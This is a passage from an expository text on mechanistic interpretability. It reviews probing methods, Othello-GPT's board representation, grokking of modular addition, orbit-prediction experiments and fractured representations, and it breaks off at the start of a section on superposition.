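Most of the findings that would count against these premises start from the claim that some state in the network tracks something in the world. To support that claim, researchers have to show that an activation carries the information and that the network uses it. One of the best-studied cases is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. It only has to track a board of 64 tiles, so anyone can work out what a correct internal state would contain.

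### Reading a variable from the activations

To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through a finished network, records the activation at one layer each time, and labels it with the value of the variable of interest. The probe learns to predict the label from the activation, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest common type is the linear probe:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

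Here $h$ is the activation, $A$ is a table with one row of weights for each possible value of the variable, and $b$ is a list of constants. Each row gives one score $s_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the variable is whether one tile is black, white or empty, and the activation is (1, 2). If the row of $A$ for black is (1, 0.5), black gets a score of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A row of (−1, 1) gives white a score of 1, and a row of (2, −1) gives empty a score of 0. If $b$ is zero, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the tile is black, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41, and training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to lower it. The researcher then tests the probe on fresh inputs.

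A probe that does well shows that the activation carries information about the variable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this as mutual information, the amount by which one variable $Y$ reduces uncertainty about another variable $X$:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty. If a tile is equally likely to be black or white, the uncertainty about its color is one bit. If the color can always be determined from an activation, that activation carries one bit of information about it.

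But the network may never use that bit. An activation of several hundred numbers has so many directions that a linear probe may well find one that matches some simple fact about the world, even if the later layers don't use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network in which one part of the activation holds a model of the world and the later layers use only the other part. A probe would recover the world model perfectly, but erasing that model would not change the network's output.

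The information may also have been in the input already. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple probe could read it from the network's input. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some geography. So researchers who find a linear map of the world's cities in a language model's activations still need to show that the model learned it.

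A probe sometimes detects a different variable from the one it was trained to detect. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well until the researchers added "not" to the statements. Their accuracy then fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

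A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but if the child gets stuck, we learn little about the adult.

### Could the probe have learned anything at all?

A powerful probe might work out the answer itself, given enough examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

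$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

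*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a trivial exercise in memorising and doesn't resemble natural language. The task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probes run on a network with random weights, so the test's score depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

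One response is to design a control that tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate internal states that led to success from those that led to failure. A probe could have scored above chance by detecting a state's position in the sequence and predicting the usual success rate there. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

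Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but no control task can show that the network uses it.

### From decodable to represented

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to make its behaviour depend on that information. Using the information must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets all four conditions when a traveller navigates with it. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nothing the traveller does depends on that information, so the map doesn't represent ink for that traveller.

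Researchers can test the last two conditions by intervening. If a model relies on a state that carries information about parts of speech, damaging that state should make the model worse at telling nouns from verbs. If the model starts confusing dogs with horses instead, the state has some other role. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may normally use the state but have another way of reaching the same answer.

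In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) considers internal states that match the world in structure, as a map does. Such matches are easy to find, so Williams adds two requirements. First, the system must be causally sensitive to the internal structure. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and someone could pair them with objects so that the neurons' hues mirror some relation between the objects, but the brain doesn't process information by hue. Second, the system's success must depend on the match. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but even if the brain uses those patterns, the asteroids don't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

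For language models, the rival explanation is usually word statistics. Williams discusses an experiment in which researchers isolated the change in activation that takes a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same change to activations for "China" led to "Beijing", though such additions had no effect in 37% of cases. The model is apparently sensitive to some relation between countries and cities, but the city could be either the country's capital or the one that texts most often mention with it. For Nigeria these may differ, since the capital is Abuja but texts may mention Lagos more. Williams suggests moving the activations closer to each pattern in turn and checking which change improves the model's performance more.

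What counts as helping depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to state facts, but succeed if its task were to produce the most likely next word. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on prediction alone gives it the task of producing likely words, but Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human ratings can add the task of giving true answers.

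This is a selection-based approach, like the one that explained how the frog's fly-detecting state could be wrong about a bee. Functional-role theories instead explain representation by what causes a state now and what the system infers or does because of it. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as those of a trained network, the resulting network would have the same representations as the trained one on a functional-role theory, but none on a selection-based theory, because nothing selected its weights.

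Functional-role theorists also need another way to explain how a state can be wrong, since they can't appeal to the function it was selected for. Beckmann and Queloz mention the view that a state can be wrong as long as other people can assess its use as correct or incorrect, a condition they think language models plausibly meet.

For Yetman, representation doesn't depend on success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost every time, but still has a map. Williams could reply that earlier, successful use settled what the map stands for.

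### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, but a list of moves records only where players placed their discs.

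Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, with activations of 512 numbers, to predict the next move from such lists. Each of its 60 tokens stood for one tile, and the network was given no information about which tiles were neighbours. One version learned from about 80% of a collection of roughly 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

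To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new one on 20 million of the remaining games. On the full range of games, the new network made errors 0.02% of the time. As Yetman argues, a look-up table of move lists couldn't do this, because a quarter of all possible games were missing from it. But the network could still have learned rules about which moves tend to follow which, without tracking the board.

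Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each tile, with the labels "black", "white" and "empty". These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Type of probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes of this type could memorise almost anything, so the comparison with the untrained network is important. On that network, the same type of probe got a quarter of the tiles wrong, so it couldn't compute the board by itself from whatever traces of the moves a random network preserves, and training must have made the board easier to read.

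### Editing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it while the network was running. They picked one tile, say a white one, and adjusted the activation until the probe gave "black" for it. Each small adjustment followed the rule

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the activation, $B'$ is the board with the one tile changed, $L$ is the loss of the probe's output $p(x)$ on that board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. This reverses ordinary probe training, which keeps the activation fixed and changes the probe. One edit wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and partly restored the old tile. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

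They then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the old board or the new one. If the new board allowed eight moves, for instance, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves on that list and any legal moves missing from it. Across 1,000 boards, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the new board.

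In another 1,000 cases, the new board was one that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network made 0.06 errors on average with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the best evidence against an explanation in terms of word statistics, because the training data contain no statistics about what follows an impossible board. For an ordinary board, someone could always say that the network responds to some complicated statistic of the moves so far, since those moves determine the board. An edit that merely disrupted the network would also be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves.

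Miracchi Titus's objection, that researchers must rule out a rival causal model built from word statistics, is therefore much weaker here than it was for BERT. A rival model could still use patterns of a few neighbouring discs instead of a whole board, but its variables would then be about the game.

The researchers also edited tiles one at a time to find which ones a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the tiles that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, which makes sense because whether a move is strong depends on more of the board than whether it is legal.

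Othello-GPT plausibly meets Yetman's conditions, at least for much of the game. It also meets Williams's, since its success at predicting moves depends on how well its internal state matches the board. On a selection-based theory, that state can also misrepresent the board. When an edit makes the state represent a white tile as black, this error explains why the network then predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. None of this shows that the network could work out the board of an unfamiliar game. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026) distinguishes that ability from using a board the network has already learned.

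### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Because linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. They labelled each tile "mine" if its disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, or "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes with the labels black, white and empty.

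A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A black disc then gives (1, 1) on Black's turn and (−1, −1) on White's. A white disc gives (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The two black points lie at opposite corners of a square and the two white points at the other corners, so no straight line can separate the colours. A nonlinear probe can find the colour by multiplying the two numbers. A linear probe can find "mine" from the first number alone.

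Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into a colour and back, so the two sets of labels carry the same information. We therefore can't tell which set the network uses by measuring how much information its activations contain. We have to look at how it works. Nanda and colleagues found that some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the list of moves to another, draw only on one player's moves at each turn, and others only on the opponent's. They could also change the owner of a disc by adding a single fixed direction to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the earlier method, which made many small adjustments. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

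The rules of Othello explain why a network would classify discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are, so one rule about "mine" and "yours" can replace two rules about colours. People looking at the board see black and white first, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

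"Mine" is also a human label, and it suggests a player with a point of view. The network predicts moves for both sides, and "belonging to the player whose turn it is" describes the state just as well. The result of a test for linear representation also depends on which quantity we choose to look for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly and the distance itself nonlinearly, and the square is arguably the more natural quantity because the law of gravity uses it.

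There is less reason to count "empty" as something the network learned. Apart from the four centre tiles, a tile is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list of moves, so a linear probe could read this from the input. Nanda and colleagues could already tell empty tiles from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, "empty" is therefore not learned. But the network has to compute who owns a disc, because that depends on all the flips since someone placed it.

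### How much of the network's play depends on the board

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct moves often appear first. From then on, filled tiles increasingly outnumber empty ones and every empty tile is more likely to be a legal move, so the network could predict legal moves with a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the board after move 30 still changed the predictions almost exactly as the rules require, with an average of 0.112 errors versus 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

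Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its model of the board. In their view, the evidence supports a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

A more sceptical view is that the network also works out the state of the board using many local rules. One rule might be that if the player has just moved to A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4, then B4 changes hands. A person would learn one rule for every line on the board, but on this view the network has separate rules for different places. There is some evidence of such rules in the network's components, though it may also have a more general procedure.

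This would make the network's procedure less abstract, but wouldn't by itself rule out a representation of the board. If many small rules set the state for B4 and later layers use that state to find legal moves, the state still meets the use criterion. Shortcuts that produce moves without using the board state are a bigger problem for that criterion.

Rules of thumb also raise the question of how robust the behaviour has to be. BERT relied on the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor paid the actor" would entail "the actor paid the doctor". The rule worked on common tests but failed on one designed to break it. Yetman concludes that robustness is always relative to a range of situations. The range tested for Othello-GPT is wide for Othello, since it includes boards that no game could produce, but it gives no evidence about other tasks.

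Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to find the board without probes. They trained seven language models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. In some cases the match reached 99%, even when the procedure used no matching pairs of activations. Different networks therefore arrive at a similar internal arrangement, which makes it less likely that the earlier results were an artefact of probing. But two networks could share an arrangement that neither uses, so the edits remain better evidence of use.

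The same models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. After training on all the random games, they made an illegal single move less than 0.1% of the time, but their error rate on the two-move test was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had the same small chance of being illegal, the two-move error rate would be at most 0.2%. The one-move test apparently overstated how well the models had learned the game.

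*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different doubt, about which distinctions such a network draws. The researchers took a network that had learned to predict moves from a million games and trained it further to output the board. The network often got the board wrong, but recovered "enough of" it to work out the legal next moves. If two boards differed only in the owner of one corner disc and allowed exactly the same moves, the network would tend to treat them alike, although a human player would call them different positions.

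This is compatible with the probes' success, since a network can encode a distinction without relying on it to learn a new task. It also fits the selection-based view, because training rewarded the network only for predicting moves. The corner disc might affect a legal move ten turns later, so training puts some pressure on the network to preserve information about it, but less than for a disc that matters now. "The board" may therefore be a human label for a state that is closer to "whatever determines the next legal moves".

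## Learning a rule or storing many cases

Othello is complicated enough that a network can play it by combining board-tracking with local shortcuts, and it is hard to measure how much the network relies on each. To find out when a network has abstracted a principle, it helps to use a task simple enough that we can write down both the rule and every case. Researchers have often used modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 4 = 2, because the count starts again after 12.

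Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each number was entered as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 14 comes after 13. A stored list of the training sums would not help with the other 70%. If the training sums were a random sample, a network that had also learned that $a + b = b + a$ could answer about 30% of the unseen sums, because it would have stored the same sums the other way round. To answer many more, it would need to capture how the numbers are arranged.

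The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was discovered because someone forgot to stop a training run before leaving for vacation.

### How the network adds

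Nanda and colleagues worked out from the trained network's weights and activations that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock works the same way, with each hour adding 30°.

The first step turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.866), and 4 is at 120°, which gives (−0.5, 0.866).

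The second step combines them, using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 10 + 4, the cosine is 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.866) × 0.866 = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.866) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.866 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. Angles repeat after a full circle, so the calculation needs no separate step for starting again after 12.

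The third step gives every possible answer a score. An answer at angle $C$ scores

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

which is highest when $C$ equals $A + B$. Here the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 positions, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. On these circles, adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round instead of one. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number next to it scores about −2.

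### Taking the procedure apart

To check that the network uses this procedure, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies (the step sizes 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the network's output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts their account left out were mostly noise.

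They also tested the layer of 512 neurons just before the output. If their account is right, the output depends on only ten directions in that layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing those directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

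Similar measurements during training explain the sudden jump. For the first 1,400 passes, the network stored sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on those frequencies, although it still did badly on the unseen sums. The network was learning the rule, but the stored sums still interfered with its output. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The rule needed less total weight than the stored sums did, so between 9,400 and 14,000 passes weight decay removed the stored sums, and accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply.

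Other types of network learn similar procedures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also grokked and combined periodic features using the same identities.

### The same answers by another route

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 positions. They called the procedure above the Clock. Its second step multiplies cosines and sines together, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When they replaced the attention with a constant, the network still learned to add perfectly, but by a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

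The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 11 + 3 all lie on one line through the centre, at 30°. The midpoint for 5 + 9 lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for ordinary neurons to compute. The score for an answer $c$ becomes

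$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle for one step. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it is zero when they are exactly opposite. So the Pizza can't do 10 + 4 on a 12-hour clock at all, because the midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock with 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

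The researchers used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. When they left the constant-attention network only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed when the numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got 100%. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

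Both networks give the same answer to pairs of numbers with the same sum. But the Clock moves all these pairs to the same point in its second step, while the Pizza keeps a trace of how far apart the numbers were, and its scores are lower when they are far apart. Checking only whether the answers are right would not reveal this difference.

Networks can also learn other solutions. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged numbers in a circle, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers didn't fully explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circular arrangement as a robust finding across studies.

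Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different in practice. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from the 2023 study and grouped all the neurons that respond to the same frequency, rather than looking at neurons one by one. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the same flat disc, which is what the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They also cite *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which describes all these networks as using a single, more general procedure, an approximate version of a method for finding a number from its remainders.

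I don't think this settles the matter, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at an early stage of the computation and Zhong and colleagues mainly at the final scores. The networks could be alike at the early stage and still differ in their final scores. But the two sides disagree about which rule the networks learned, and neither thinks the networks stored the sums.

Networks also grok modular multiplication, but their activations seemed to involve every frequency at once, which suggested a messy procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with seven positions, the powers of 3, from the first to the sixth, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their places in this list, 2 + 3 = 5, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12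 is 5 more than 7. In the paper's analysis, which used this kind of order, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to multiply by adding places. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the rule was hard to see until researchers looked for the right quantity.

### Predicting orbits without the law of force

Planets are a harder test, because two different principles predict their paths. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

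$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also covers things that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as what happens when a second star passes by.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests networks on orbits as well as Othello, asking whether a network that learns to predict the paths of planets, as Kepler did, also learns the law of force behind them, as Newton did. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. If the network already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have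 been enough for it to learn this task.

After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its outputs. They got five different formulas from five samples of systems, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. As a control, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

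The control had an advantage, though. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the network could hardly have learned the planet's mass from its orbit. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a wrong formula. So missing information probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

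In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. They mostly predicted the remaining values badly. Their training data certainly included Newton's law in words, so a model can state a principle and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the first network's failure to its setup. The researchers who built it had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more similar than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, so the network's representation of the planet's position was too imprecise for it to compute $1/r^2$.

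Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added a little noise during training, to stop small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

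With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue it. With two, there is an easier way. If $x_t$ is the planet's position at time $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $a$ is the acceleration, then

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The network only has to add the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

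This reply is limited because every orbit in the new experiment was around a star of the same strength, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. The evidence also comes only from probes, without interventions. Still, the result changes what the original failure means, because a network that continues ellipses has a rule, since a few numbers describe the whole orbit. The long-memory networks also made better predictions than the short-memory ones, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. The networks were trained to predict undisturbed orbits, and Kepler's principle was better for that purpose.

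### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the network's behaviour on a new task showed that it lacked the underlying principle. But Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can behave perfectly on every possible input and still lack the principle behind its answers.

Their example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should be the parents of the next generation. A small network produces each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each neuron also has an activation for every pixel, so its activations can be shown as a picture too.

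The researchers also trained a network with the same layout in the usual way, starting from random weights, until it produced a skull that looked identical. In the bred network, the neurons' pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, nothing was symmetrical until the final output, and many neurons had busy patterns that looked nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink in the bred network, but only distorted the picture in the trained one.

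Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it stores one piece of information (what half a skull looks like) in separate pieces, and *entangled*, because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. If a model had one procedure for addition, changing the objects shouldn't change the answer. Newer models get such questions right, but they may still have separate procedures, since the skull network also produced the right image from a fractured representation.

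The researchers also tried other directions in the space of activations, and random changes to many weights at once, and found the same disorder. This makes it less plausible that the trained network is orderly in some way that single neurons don't show, as the multiplication networks were, though the researchers couldn't try every way of describing the network.

I think a more serious objection is that the trained network was trained on every pixel, so using one side of the skull to work out the other would not have helped. In the addition experiment, 70% of the sums were left out of training, and weight decay discouraged the network from storing cases. Hiding part of the skull's right half during training would be a fairer test. The comparison also favours the bred network, because visitors kept choosing pictures whose offspring were still recognisable, and so selected for networks that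 change in orderly ways.

Later work suggests that ordinary training can avoid at least some of the disorder. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular neurons. On division with a clock of 97 positions, networks with the extra reward grokked in about a twelfth of the training steps that weight decay alone required, not counting the work of training the second network. So regular internal structure seems connected with success on new cases, as Kumar and colleagues suspected, but how much of it a network develops depends on what the training rewards.

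### Asking about one task at a time

Beckmann and Queloz conclude from findings like these that a single language model can store passages of text word for word, learn which words tend to follow which, pick up rough rules of thumb, and form compact circuits. Learning a better method doesn't make the cruder ones disappear. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism handles a given task in a given model, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand.

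The small transformer learned a general rule for addition, but *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". So we can't assume that a larger network has the tidier procedure.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view by defining understanding. A system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and reliably supports predictions. A regularity is real if it predicts better than chance and takes less space to describe than a list of the cases. Understanding then comes in degrees, from a pure list of cases to a few principles that cover everything. He thinks deep networks usually fall in between, with many pieces that each work locally but don't add up to a single theory.

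This gives us a way to test for a shared rule. Suppose a model adds pencils and chickens correctly. If it uses one procedure for both, damaging the part that adds pencils should make it equally bad at adding chickens. If it can still add chickens, it has at least two procedures, even though it answered both kinds of problem correctly before the damage. The same test could show whether a model uses one mechanism to track both a stapler moved between drawers and a character moving between rooms.

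Modular addition is a clear counterexample to the argument that statistical training can yield only correlations. Over the full set of sums, knowing one of the two numbers doesn't help predict the answer, because all 113 answers remain equally likely. Both numbers are needed to determine it, and the network had never seen most of the pairs it was tested on. Counts of which symbols occur together therefore can't explain its success.

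The training history is also a problem for the argument. After 1,400 passes the network had stored its sums, and after 14,000 it had learned a rule. The loss function and training data were the same throughout, and the network got every training sum right at both points, so nobody could have told from those facts alone whether it had stored the sums or learned a rule. Freeborn describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which networks that could memorise completely random labels still generalised well when the labels were real.

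Miracchi Titus's preference for the simpler explanation doesn't help the argument here either, because five circles explain the 12,769 correct answers much more simply than thousands of separate associations do. The network arrived at those circles by reducing the size of its weights.

Defenders of the argument can still say that many of a large model's answers may come from stored text and shortcuts, and the orbit experiment shows that nearly perfect predictions don't rule this out. But they would have to make that case for each task, since it no longer follows from how the model was trained. They can also point out that the addition network's rule applies to 113 symbols, and that nothing connects these symbols to hours, apples or anything else in the world. That is true, but it is the argument from grounding, and defenders who make it concede that the network has learned more than correlations.

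## Finding the network's units: neurons and extracted features

Researchers studying the Othello and addition networks knew the tasks well enough to guess which variables to look for. When "black" and "white" gave poor results for Othello, they could try "mine" and "yours". But a probe tests only for the variable a researcher chooses, and a language model might track anything people write about, so researchers can't guess every variable. They therefore want a method that takes a network's activations and identifies the units the network uses.

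Such a method could easily get the boundaries wrong, because there are endlessly many ways to divide an activation into parts, just as 12 is 7 + 5 but also 10 + 2. If a method imposes its own division, its results reflect the method's distinctions, which may differ from the network's. The two main candidates for the network's own parts are single neurons and features that a second network extracts from the activations.

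### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious choice of unit, but many respond to apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In*, introduced an explanation called *superposition*. A network may need to track many more features than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

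$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

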